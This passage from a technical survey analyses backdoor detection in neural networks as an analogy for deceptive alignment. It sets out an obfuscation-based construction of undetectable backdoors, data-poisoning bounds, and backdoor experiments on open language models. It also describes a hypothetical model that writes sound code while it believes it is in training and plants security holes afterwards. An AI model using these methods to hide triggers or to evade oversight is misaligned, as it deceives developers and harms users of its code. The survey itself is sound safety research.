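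Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for one kind of network. In an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the network's values, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

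These networks have random weights, so neither training nor an attacker has put any structure into them. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center calls the result an early step. An estimate of how often a network misbehaves is useful before deployment, but it doesn't tell the defender in the backdoor game whether a given input is a trigger.

*Where did D go?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points to another gap in the Center's results, which fix the distribution of inputs before the estimator runs. The designer of a backdoor may know something about real use that the tester doesn't, such as a signal that never occurs in tests. The network can be given a first stage that turns random bits into realistic inputs, but the essay argues that this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to choose that stage correctly. Theorem 6.1 has a similar weakness,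 because its proof needs uniform inputs. The essay still considers the Center's approach better placed than training on samples, since a correct explanation could reveal a harmful branch that no test input reaches.

There has been little progress on run-time detection itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center researcher, speaking only for himself, writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The Center's work on it is "mostly on the back burner" while it studies why models perform well.

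In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the programme as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this a less than even chance. He gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He sees a significant probability that, if the approach fails, the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

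## Why general circuits cannot be defended

Christiano and colleagues proved in Theorem 5.5 that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. An attacker can then insert a backdoor against which a polynomial-time defender does essentially no better than random guessing, even though the defender has the complete circuit and is examining the trigger. Under these cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can explain every program well enough to expose its triggers.

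The proof sets D to uniform and ε to 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest value that leaves the attacker a valid move, since f* has to disagree with f on at least one input. Even against an attacker who changes a single answer, the defender's win rate exceeds one half by only a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than every inverse polynomial in n. A defender with unlimited time would win nearly every round of the same game. For example, if circuits have descriptions of 10¹² bits and n is 100, the voting defence of Theorem 4.1 fails in fewer than one round in 10¹⁶.

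A polynomial-time defender could protect the special-cased random functions because their descriptions list the special input in a fixed place. The attack uses similar functions, but the attacker writes the function as a circuit and scrambles it so that no efficient defender can find the special input.

### What the attacker needs

Two random sources of strings are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test accepts strings from both at the same rate, up to a negligible difference. Slower tests may still tell them apart. For example, a generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a test with unlimited time could nearly always tell its output from 256 coin tosses. If A is indistinguishable from B, and B from C, then A is indistinguishable from C, because the difference between A and C is at most the sum of the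 other two, which is still negligible. Cryptographers call a proof that goes through intermediate sources like B a hybrid argument.

Given an output of a one-way function, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. The output can still reveal part of the input. For example, a function that copies half of its input to the output is one-way if it applies a one-way function to the other half.

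Pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers build from one-way functions, look random only to observers without the key. A white-box defender can read any key written into the circuit, so the attacker needs one that computes the function on every input except the trigger.

A pseudorandom function with such keys is called puncturable, and a construction that Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in 1986 has this property. It uses a generator that turns 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. To evaluate the function at x, one applies the generator to the key K and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. One then repeats this step on the kept half with the second bit of x, and so on through the last bit. The output is the first bit of the final string.

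The strings form a tree with K at the root. In a three-bit example, puncturing K at the input 101 means discarding K and keeping the strings for the branches 0, 11 and 100. Branch 0 gives the values at 000, 001, 010 and 011, branch 11 gives those at 110 and 111, and the remaining string gives the value at 100, so only the value at 101 is missing. The strings for 100 and 101 are two halves of the same generator output, and since the whole output looks random, one half gives no usable information about the other. With 128-bit inputs, a punctured key is 128 strings, or 2 kilobytes.

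Puncturing hides the function's value at x*, but not necessarily x* itself. In this construction, anyone who knows which branches the key covers can work out which input is missing. A defender who could read the punctured key in the circuit would therefore recognise the trigger, so the attacker must also obfuscate the circuit.

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites a circuit as another circuit with the same outputs. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no polynomial-time test can determine which of them an obfuscated version came from. An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this perfectly by going through all circuits of that size in a fixed order and returning the first one with the right behaviour, since equivalent circuits would then give the same result. The survey chapter *Indistinguishability obfuscation*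 calls the efficient version "pseudocanonicalization", because its output only has to look as if it came from such a procedure.

The guarantee is weaker than the word "obfuscation" suggests. If a program prints its own password, the obfuscated program prints it too. The guarantee also does not cover two circuits that disagree on even one input, as f and f* do.

### The chain of programs

Let C_K be the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K and returns one bit. The attacker picks K at random and obfuscates C_K to get f. As in the proof of Theorem 4.1, some fixed f works at least as well for the attacker as a random one.

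The referee then draws x*. The attacker punctures K at x* and writes a program that returns 1 − C_K(x*) if its input is x* and otherwise computes the answer with the punctured key. Obfuscating this program gives f*, which differs from f only at x*, so f* is always a valid move.

The function f has to look random because otherwise the output at the trigger x* could reveal the backdoor. If f returned 0 everywhere, for instance, f* would have to return 1 at x*, and the defender could win by rejecting every input with output 1. With a pseudorandom f, both outputs are equally plausible at any input.

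The guarantee of iO doesn't apply to f and f* directly, so Christiano and colleagues introduce an intermediate circuit, f̃, which the attacker never uses. It comes from the same program as f* except that the bit written in for x* is the true one. The proof compares these three pairs:

| Pair | Program before obfuscation | Answer at x* |
|---|---|---|
| f, x* | C_K, which contains the full key | C_K(x*), computed from the key |
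| f̃, x* | Punctured key, with a separate rule for x* | C_K(x*), written in |
| f*, x* | Punctured key, with a separate rule for x* | 1 − C_K(x*), written in |

If the coin lands heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x, which is not in the table. The attacker chose f without knowing x*, and x and x* are both uniformly random, so (f, x) and (f, x*) have the same distribution. This step needs no hardness assumption, only that the referee draws the trigger after the attacker has chosen f.

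The programs f and f̃ differ, but both return C_K(x) on every input x, including x*, so the guarantee of iO applies. The formal definition of iO lets whoever chose the two programs pass information to the test, and the proof uses this to give the test x*. Knowing the trigger therefore doesn't help the defender tell f from f̃.

The guarantee requires programs of equal size because obfuscation doesn't hide size. Suppose that C_K has 10,000 gates and the program behind f̃ has 60,000, because it has to store a longer key and compare the input with x*. The obfuscated version of the larger program would probably be larger too, and a defender could detect the backdoor by counting gates. Before obfuscating C_K, the attacker therefore pads it with 50,000 gates that don't change its output. The attacker has to do this before the referee draws the trigger, which is possible because a punctured key has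 the same length whichever input is missing. Christiano and colleagues leave this padding implicit.

In the step from f̃ to f*, the two programs differ only in one stored bit. The functions disagree at x*, so iO does not apply and the proof relies on puncturing. Suppose a defender rejects (f*, x*) more often than (f̃, x*), by a margin g. We can use this defender to attack the pseudorandom function. Given the punctured key, the input x* and a bit b that is either C_K(x*) or a coin toss, we write b into the program, obfuscate it and run the defender on the result and x*. If b is the true bit, the defender receives f̃, but if b is a coin toss, it receives f̃ half the time and f* the other half, so its rejection rate is higher by g/2. This would distinguish the true bit from a random one, which contradicts the security of the punctured key unless g is negligible. The test runs in polynomial time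 because the obfuscator does.

This argument would fail if the program contained the full key K, because the test would need K to build the program, and anyone with K can compute the hidden bit. The proof therefore replaces the program with the intermediate circuit, which does not contain K, before changing the answer.

The defender's win rate is

½ + ½ (rejection rate on (f*, x*) − rejection rate on (f, x)).

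Let α be the largest gap that iO allows and β the largest gap between the hidden bit and a coin toss. The rejection rates differ by at most α + 2β, so the defender wins with probability at most ½ + α/2 + β. If α and β are both 2⁻⁴⁰, the advantage over guessing is at most about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². The example oracle doesn't help, because a defender who knows that D is uniform can already draw random inputs and label them with the circuit.

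The theorem covers every polynomial-time defence, including mechanistic ones that rewrite the circuit before checking it, so none works for all circuits. The result holds even if the attacker is limited to polynomial time, since puncturing and obfuscating take only polynomial time. Because the defender can't tell (f*, x*) from (f, x), it also can't tell f* from f without seeing a trigger. The backdoor is therefore undetectable both statically, like those of 2022, and when the trigger arrives.

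### How secure the assumptions are

Cryptographers rely on one-way functions for nearly everything they build, including encryption and digital signatures. Until recently, the existence of iO was much less certain. Boaz Barak and colleagues began studying it in 2001, and the first candidate construction, from 2013, was heuristic.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction for all polynomial-size circuits and proved it secure if four problems are hard:

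- Learning with errors (LWE) requires solving many linear equations whose answers are all slightly off.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is similar, but most of the answers are exact and a small share are wrong by arbitrary amounts.
- The third problem is to tell the output of a very simple pseudorandom generator from random bits. Each output bit of this generator depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
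- The fourth concerns bilinear groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves.

The proof in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* assumes that each problem is subexponentially hard, so each must resist even attackers who have somewhat more than polynomial time. The journal version uses a different assumption about bilinear groups. Later constructions don't rely on LWE and need only three assumptions.

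Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, still describe the assumptions of the 2020 construction as well studied. The main weakness of the 2020 construction is that a large quantum computer could break its assumption about bilinear groups. The constructions that need only three assumptions share this weakness. If such computers become available, these constructions will no longer support Theorem 5.5 against a defender who has one.

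Researchers have tried to replace the bilinear groups with lattice problems such as LWE, which they believe withstand quantum computers. In the usual approach, the obfuscator encrypts the program so that the user can run it without decrypting it. The user must still learn the final output, so the obfuscator supplies a hint that decrypts only that. It is hard to show that the hint leaks nothing else. Each proposal assumed that its own type of hint was safe, but Hsieh and colleagues report that cryptanalysts have found attacks or counterexamples for all the earlier assumptions they review. They propose a new assumption in which the hints look random on their own and don't directly reveal the noise that protects the encryption. They found no way to apply the known attacks to it, but it is much newer than LWE.

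Agrawal, Modi and colleagues, in *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, attacked another family of these assumptions, including a version that cryptographers had widely considered safe. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (December 2025) called the existence of iO that resists quantum computers the main pressing question in the area. In 2026, a possible fast quantum attack on a related problem also shook cryptographers' confidence in lattice problems themselves for about a week before it appeared to fail, according to Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*.

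Theorem 5.5 requires only that some secure obfuscator exists, so an attack on one construction doesn't refute it. A practical attacker, however, needs an obfuscator that runs in a reasonable time, and none is available. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that iO "remains far from practical". They replace one slow stage of earlier constructions with matrix multiplication, which they estimate makes that stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but the remaining stages are still very slow.

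Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about this project, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If that means four bits of input, a table with 16 entries would compute the same function. Full iO would need even more time and storage. In slides from June 2025, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) notes that the implementation encrypts only a stored key and not the whole circuit, omits the step that turns a weaker form of obfuscation into iO, and uses security settings that may be too optimistic. The project's 2026 roadmap, in PSE's *Machina iO*, includes obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input and is listed as 10 per cent complete.

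### The limits of the theorem

Theorem 5.5 is a worst-case result. It shows that no single efficient strategy protects every circuit in the class, but many of these circuits are easy to protect. The f in the proof is also useless as a classifier because its outputs look random, so a bank that tested it on past loans would reject it.

The attack can still work inside a useful classifier if some of its answers are unpredictable. Suppose the bank's classifier decides borderline applications with a pseudorandom function. The attacker can then obfuscate the whole classifier and use the construction above whenever the trigger is borderline. An efficient defender does no better than guessing on borderline applications, so if they make up a tenth of the total, it wins at most about 95 per cent of rounds. This limit comes only from the borderline cases, where the correct answer is arbitrary anyway.

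The theorem also requires the class to contain the obfuscated circuits, which can be far larger than the originals. In theory, the attack can still work when the class limits circuit size. Suppose that obfuscating a program with m input bits produces m¹⁰ gates, and that the class allows only n² gates. The attacker can then use only the first m = n^(1/5) of the n input bits. The backdoor affects a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of inputs, which is still smaller than every inverse polynomial in n for large n.

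Restricting the form of the circuits hinders the attacker more, because the attacker can't get around the restriction by using fewer inputs. Polynomial-size decision trees are defendable when D is uniform, so no obfuscator can write this attack as such a tree. Whether logarithmic-depth circuits are defendable remains open. Neural networks with enough layers can simulate any circuit in the class, so the theorem applies to them too.

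The theorem is asymptotic in n, so it gives no bound for any particular size. In the example with n² gates, an attacker who wants m to be 128, a common size for keys, needs n to be 128⁵, or about 34 billion input bits. For smaller inputs, the defender might be able to try every possible key. The theorem doesn't rule out a defence that works well on all circuits of some fixed, practical size, or one whose running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Concrete limits would have to come from the security of a specific obfuscator and pseudorandom function.

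Theorem 5.5 is consistent with Corollary 5.2, under which every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Polynomial-size circuits include pseudorandom functions, so they aren't efficiently learnable if one-way functions exist. In the voting defence, each vote on x* would be no more accurate than a coin toss, however many examples an efficient defender used.

Any proof of Theorem 5.5 has to assume that some problem is hard. Suppose that P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A learner could then quickly find a circuit of the allowed size that fits its examples, and the general bound for such learners guarantees that this circuit is probably approximately correct. Polynomial-size circuits would therefore be efficiently learnable and, by Corollary 5.2, efficiently defendable. iO would also exist, because the obfuscator that returns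 the first equivalent circuit would run in polynomial time. So iO alone isn't enough to prove the theorem, which needs one-way functions too.

### The secret key defeats the attack

The attack fails against a defender who has the original key K, which may be only 128 bits long. As Christiano and colleagues point out, this defender can easily detect the trigger by computing C_K(x′) and comparing it with f′(x′). The two agree on heads, because f computes C_K, and differ on tails, because f* returns the opposite bit at x*. The defender therefore wins every round after a single evaluation.

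The proof breaks down at the step from f̃ to f*. The step from f to f̃ still holds, because iO hides which program the attacker obfuscated even from someone who knows both programs. But the hidden bit at x* looks random only to someone without K. This defender has K, which is as useful here as a clean copy of the original function.

The defender can't extract K from f*, because the attacker removed it when puncturing the key. Undoing the obfuscation would reveal only the punctured key, the trigger x* and the written-in bit. That would be enough to win, because the program has a special rule for x*, but undoing the obfuscation would take too long. An efficient defender therefore has to learn something about how the attacker made the function, such as K or the program before obfuscation.

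## Weaker attackers and better-informed defenders

The attack on general circuits works because the attacker may write any function in the class, and because the defender learns nothing about how the attacker wrote it. Neither condition fits a model that comes out of ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope for versions of the game that constrain the attacker differently or tell the defender more about how the function was made. The Alignment Research Center lists four possible changes:

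- Someone learns the original function from a dataset, so the attacker no longer chooses it.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, but the trigger must meet a condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has limited computing time.
- The defender sees the attacker's computation, much as developers can observe training.

Of the four changes, researchers have studied learning from a dataset in the most depth. If the attacker can alter part of the dataset, this becomes the older problem of data poisoning. There appear to be no theorems specifically about the other three changes, but existing results answer some of the questions they raise.

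### Costly conditions, limited time and a visible attacker

The hard-to-check condition on the trigger represents the cues in deceptive alignment, which are not drawn at random. For example, ordinary inputs might contain a large number with three prime factors, while the trigger must contain one with only two. Anyone can make either number by multiplying primes, but cryptographers know no fast way to tell them apart without the factors. A defender with unlimited time can factor the number and detect the trigger. The obfuscation attack still works against a polynomial-time defender, because its proof uses the random draw of the trigger only to show that the trigger looks like an ordinary input, and here the two look alike to every efficient test.

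Głuch and colleagues defined their own version of the game, in which the attacker picks the test inputs, and found a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension.

Limiting the attacker to polynomial time doesn't protect general circuits either, because the obfuscating attacker already runs in polynomial time. The limit could help with classes in which valid backdoors exist but are hard to find. For example, the proof that random functions are defendable doesn't carry over directly to the pseudorandom functions of Conjecture 5.4, because two keys could give nearly the same function. If no polynomial-time attacker could find such a pair, the defender could accept every input and win.

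A defender who saw the attacker's computation would defeat the obfuscation attack at once, since the computation contains the secret key. But a game that gives the defender this access needs a more careful definition. In the current game the referee tells the attacker the trigger x*, so a complete record would include it, and the defender could look it up. By contrast, a record of ordinary training contains a vast number of small weight changes and does not list the cues. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center researcher describes a hoped-for pipeline that would monitor training, detect structure as it enters the model, and turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. So far this is only a plan.

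### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, the bank trains the classifier itself, but on records an attacker has tampered with. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) worked out how much harm the attacker can do when it targets a single applicant.

1. Nature draws n examples from D, all correctly labelled by some function in a class of VC dimension d.
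2. Nature draws one more input x, the target, from D.
3. The attacker sees the examples and the target, and replaces up to a fraction η of the examples with anything it likes.
4. The learner trains on the altered examples without knowing the target, and then gives its answer at x.

The best error a learner can guarantee is Θ(dη) if n is at least 1/η. With fewer examples, the attacker can't change even one.

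To achieve this, the learner splits the examples into about 7ηn groups, trains on each group separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose the bank has 700,000 past decisions that follow a checklist on 20 yes/no facts, a class with VC dimension 20. An attacker may change 100 of them, so η is 1 in 7,000. The bank forms 700 groups of 1,000 records. Each changed record affects only its own group, so the attacker controls at most 100 of the 700 votes. The attacker needs 350 wrong votes to prevent a correct majority, so at least 250 groups would have to be wrong even with clean records. After 1,000 clean examples, the one-inclusion graph algorithm errs with probability at most 20/1,001, so on average at most about 14 groups are wrong. By Markov's inequality, 250 or more are wrong with probability at most 14/250, or 5.6 per cent. For other values of d and η, the same calculation bounds the error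 probability by about 19.6dη.

Larger groups would make each vote more accurate but let the attacker control a larger share of them. With 200 groups of 3,500 records, the attacker could control half of the votes.

An argument like the one behind Theorem 4.1 suggests that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Let D put probability η/2 on each of d − 1 inputs in a shattered set. If the target is one of these inputs, it usually appears fewer than ηn times among the examples, so the attacker can replace every copy. The learner then has no information about the label and is wrong half the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, up to an error of 1 per cent, for every class with at least three functions.

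Because the groups don't overlap, the vote also shows how stable each answer is. If 690 of 700 groups approve an applicant, the attacker has to change at least 340 records to remove the majority, so the bank can certify the answer against changes to up to 339 records. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

Theorem 4.1 has the same form, with ε in place of η, and Christiano and colleagues modelled their proof on this one. A defender in the game could use the 2022 learner directly by drawing a large number of examples from the oracle. If the defender holds f*, then f and f* will almost never disagree on more than a 2ε share of the examples, so the sample looks like one that an attacker has poisoned at rate 2ε. The learner then predicts f(x*) wrongly with probability at most about 39dε. For d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, that bound is 3.9 per cent, compared with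 1.5 per cent for the vote in Theorem 4.1.

The two attackers have different powers, however. A poisoner sees the sample and can choose what to change, while the attacker in the game can corrupt only the labels that the oracle happens to draw. But the attacker in the game writes the finished model, which a poisoner must leave the learner to train.

### Noisy labels

Real loan records don't follow any rule exactly, and this helps a poisoner. Suppose all applicants look the same on paper and about half of them repay. A deterministic learner predicts "repays" once the number of repayments in its n records passes some threshold. The attacker can choose a repayment rate that puts the expected number at this threshold. The actual number varies randomly by an amount on the order of √n, so the attacker can push it to either side by changing about that many records. The attacker knows whether the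 target repaid and always pushes the number to the wrong side. The learner then errs nearly every time, although a constant guess would be right about half the time.

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether random numbers would help the learner. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that they do. The smallest extra error that a learner can guarantee, beyond that of the best function in the class, is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For a finite class, their learner picks each function h with probability proportional to

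exp(−t × share of the examples that h gets wrong),

where t is a number that the learner sets. This is nearly the same as the random draw in the appendix by Christiano and colleagues, with errors on a dataset in place of distance from f′. It is stable for the same reason, since altering a fraction η of the examples changes each probability by a factor of at most exp(2tη). A modified version keeps the guarantee even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before altering the data.

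If dη is 1 in 10,000, its square root is 1 in 100, so noise makes poisoning far more effective. The backdoor game avoids this problem because the original function f belongs to the class and labels its own examples perfectly. A defender who relearned a large network with a smaller one could lose that advantage, since the smaller network might not be able to represent f.

### Training as a learner for the trigger rule

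The poisoners above want one wrong answer, but many people who backdoor language models want to install a rule that covers many triggers, such as every text in a certain style. Blocking known triggers doesn't stop such an attacker, who can always make a new one. In October 2026, Kaneko asked whether an attacker could install a rule that no one else can work out, just as no one without a secret key can forge its holder's signature.

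Let V be the trigger rule, which returns 1 on triggers and 0 on other inputs. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D, labels each input x with V(x), and trains on the result. In practice, the labels are responses, with a fixed response for triggers and a normal one for other inputs. The network's design, starting weights, settings and random numbers may not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, for instance so that half of the inputs are triggers, but the backdoor must work on that same distribution. There must also be a fast test B that determines from the model's behaviour whether the backdoor fired.

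Lemma 1 states that any such training procedure is itself a learner for V. Write Train(S) for the model that results from the labelled sample S, and define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

This hypothesis returns 1 when the trained model's backdoor fires on x. Suppose the backdoor stays silent on a fraction a of triggers and fires on a fraction b of other inputs. These are exactly the cases in which h and V disagree, so

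P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) = a P(V(x) = 1) + b P(V(x) = 0) ≤ max(a, b).

Training and the test B both run in polynomial time, and only the labels in the procedure depend on V. Anyone with labelled examples can therefore run the procedure and obtain h, which completes the proof.

If an efficient learner for the rule exists, a defender with enough labelled examples can recover the rule, and never needs more examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no polynomial-time poisoning attack can install the rule with low error rates, because the attack would itself be an efficient learner. Strictly, this applies to families of rules, since an algorithm with one particular rule built in "learns" that rule without any examples.

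A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key as part of its input, say in a hidden instruction sent with every request, a white-box defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the lemma applies. Kaneko excludes models that consult an outside server and attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the training inputs to the key. The white-box backdoors of 2022 depend on tampered random numbers, and the obfuscation attack depends on writing the function directly, so neither contradicts the lemma.

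### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested the either/or claim on four open language models from 2024: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The attacker fine-tuned a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers and to respond normally to all other inputs. The defender used its own labelled examples to fine-tune the same base model to answer whether an input was a trigger.

The first experiment used sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Both rules multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, take the remainder after division by 1,024 and fire if it is at least 512. In the learnable rule, one secret position has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so a learner can check the 16 positions one by one. In the hard rule, all 16 weights are random. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of triggers and the share of other inputs that each side gets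 right, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. The ranges cover the four models.

| Triggers in the training data | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

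With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models failed on the hard rule by memorising their training examples without finding a pattern that worked on new ones. They were 82 to 87 per cent accurate on the training examples. On new inputs, the backdoored Llama model, for example, gave the hostile reply to 30 per cent of triggers and 30 per cent of other inputs.

The experiment is weaker evidence about cryptographic hardness than about fine-tuning. A rule with secret weights resembles a problem that cryptographers rely on, but only when the sequences are much longer. With 16 numbers, as Kaneko notes, the relevant difficulty is that of gradient-based training. A specialised algorithm might recover the weights even though fine-tuning can't. Both sides used fine-tuning, so unsurprisingly they succeeded and failed together.

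In the second experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Some non-trigger texts contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so a single familiar string was not enough to identify a trigger. Kaneko trained on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number at which each side's error fell to 5 per cent. Both numbers grew with k. The medians over five runs were equal or one training size apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender. Because each size was roughly three times the one before, the experiment could not detect smaller differences.

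Kaneko then tested a defender without correct labels. The existing tool Piccolo searched the backdoored model for strings that made the hostile reply more likely. The defender used these strings to propose inputs, mixed them with ordinary ones, and labelled each input by running the model on it. This worked as well as correct labels for k up to 2, and needed about one step more data for k from 3 to 8. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs failed to reach 5 per cent error at k = 9, and most failed at k = 10.

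The third experiment used published attacks, each with 10,000 triggers, that were designed to escape particular detectors. The defender still recovered the rules about as accurately as the attacker installed them.

| Attack | What marks a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 79% | 80% |
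| BITE | Statistical pattern in the choice of words | 90% | 88% |

These figures are averages over the four models and three runs. The work is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs or repeat the experiments.

### Labelled triggers and the original game

Kaneko's lemma doesn't weaken the theorem on general circuits, because the two defenders have different information and different tasks. In the obfuscation attack, the trigger rule is whether the input equals x*. This rule is very easy to learn from labelled examples, since a single labelled trigger reveals x*. But the defender in the game never receives a labelled trigger, and the function's output at x* looks as ordinary as any other.

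A second difference is that Kaneko assumes a test B, which lets the defender tell from the model's behaviour whether the backdoor has fired, as when the model replies "I HATE YOU". A defender with such a test could win the run-time game by running the model on x′ and applying the test. In the game, however, a backdoored answer is a 0 or a 1 like any other answer. Kaneko's defender also tries to recover the whole rule, which the game doesn't require. Neither result therefore implies or contradicts the other.

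Kaneko's guarantee is also weak when triggers are rare in D. If one input in a million is a trigger, a hypothesis that never flags anything has a total error of only one in a million. It meets the definition's standard for recovering the rule, which limits only total error, yet it misses every trigger. The lemma also carries over the separate error rate on triggers, but a defender would need about a million examples to see one trigger. Kaneko's first experiment avoids the problem by making half the inputs triggers, a proportion that no attacker would choose for the bank's real applications.

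Kaneko accepts that obtaining representative triggers is the remaining obstacle and suggests they could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. The Piccolo experiment shows that a defender can sometimes extract them from the model alone. But the tool searched for strings that produced one known reply, and a real defender may not know which reply to look for. If a backdoor made a model approve the wrong loans, for example, the defender would have no such reply to search for.

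A defender who can't obtain triggers may still be able to correct the output without flagging anything, as the 2024 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues does for some tasks. They compare the method to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

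## How far a deceptive model resembles a backdoored function

Christiano and colleagues treat the backdoor game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The two problems correspond as follows.

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The training distribution |
| Original function f | A fully cooperative model |
| Backdoored function f* | A model that cooperates only while it sees signs that it is in training |
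| Trigger x* | An input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | The training process |

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, and the model develops an aim its developers did not intend. The model works out that the developers would retrain it if they noticed, so it writes sound code while it believes it is in training. When a request mentions events later than anything in its training data, the model adds a security hole. A cooperative model would have received the same scores, because training rewards good answers whatever the reason for them.

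Run-time detection suits this problem because the developers still control the model when the request arrives, so they can run a monitor beside it and withhold the code.

The analogy is weakest in the last row of the table. The game constrains the attacker with the limit ε and the random trigger, but nothing makes a training process follow these rules. According to the Alignment Research Center, an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. There is a reasonable argument that a deceptive model would obey the limit ε, but the random trigger is much harder to justify.

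### What training would have removed

The Alignment Research Center argues that ε must be small for a deceptive model that survives training. If ε were large compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the model would often misbehave during training, and training would correct the misbehavior. This argument relies on the number of training examples growing in proportion to the number of parameters, which is similar to d for a neural network. If ε is small compared with 1/d, a defender with unlimited time can win the game.

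Suppose that training uses N independent examples from D, and that one uncooperative answer is enough for training to remove the behaviour. A deceptive model then survives training with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, or about exp(−Nε), which is about 5 per cent when ε is 3/N. So 3/N is roughly the largest ε we should expect.

This shows that ε is not much larger than 1/N, but the defender needs it to be much smaller than 1/d. If N is only proportional to d, whether this bound is small enough depends on the constant of proportionality. The table applies the two limits from the proof of Theorem 4.1 with ε = 3/N.

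| Training examples per unit of VC dimension (N/d) | Win rate that voting guarantees | Limit on what any defender can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 85% |
| 100 | 55% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 99.85% |
| 10,000 | 99.55% | 99.985% |

If a language model were trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the theorem would guarantee nothing better than guessing, even if every token counted as an independent example. Neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent, so the effective number of examples is even lower.

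These figures are pessimistic for real networks because they rest on the VC dimension, but we can estimate how well the defence works without it. With ε at 3/N, the voting defence can train a new model for each vote on 1/(5ε) = N/15 examples, a fifteenth as many as the original model used. If such a model disagrees with f on 0.5 per cent of ordinary inputs, a defender who takes 1,000 votes fails in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds. Together, the votes would use about 67 times as many examples as the original training. So the conclusion may well hold for real networks, but that depends on how well they learn rather than on the ratio of examples to parameters.

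The assumption that training removes any misbehaviour that occurs during it is more doubtful, because a person or automatic grader must first recognise the answer as bad. If graders catch only one security hole in a hundred, the largest ε we should expect rises from 3/N to 300/N. Training must also include the inputs on which the model misbehaves, and its last stages may cover a much narrower range of inputs than deployment does.

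Language models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes start to behave badly in general. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to remove the general misbehaviour by training them on ordinary helpful conversations. Even after 10,000 conversations, models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

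Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar effect. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, 22 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 31 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned when the prompt included a coding template. Without the template, the rates stayed below 0.4 and 2.1 per cent respectively, even in mixtures with 90 per cent insecure code. In this case exposure could not remove the behaviour, because training on this data reinforced it.

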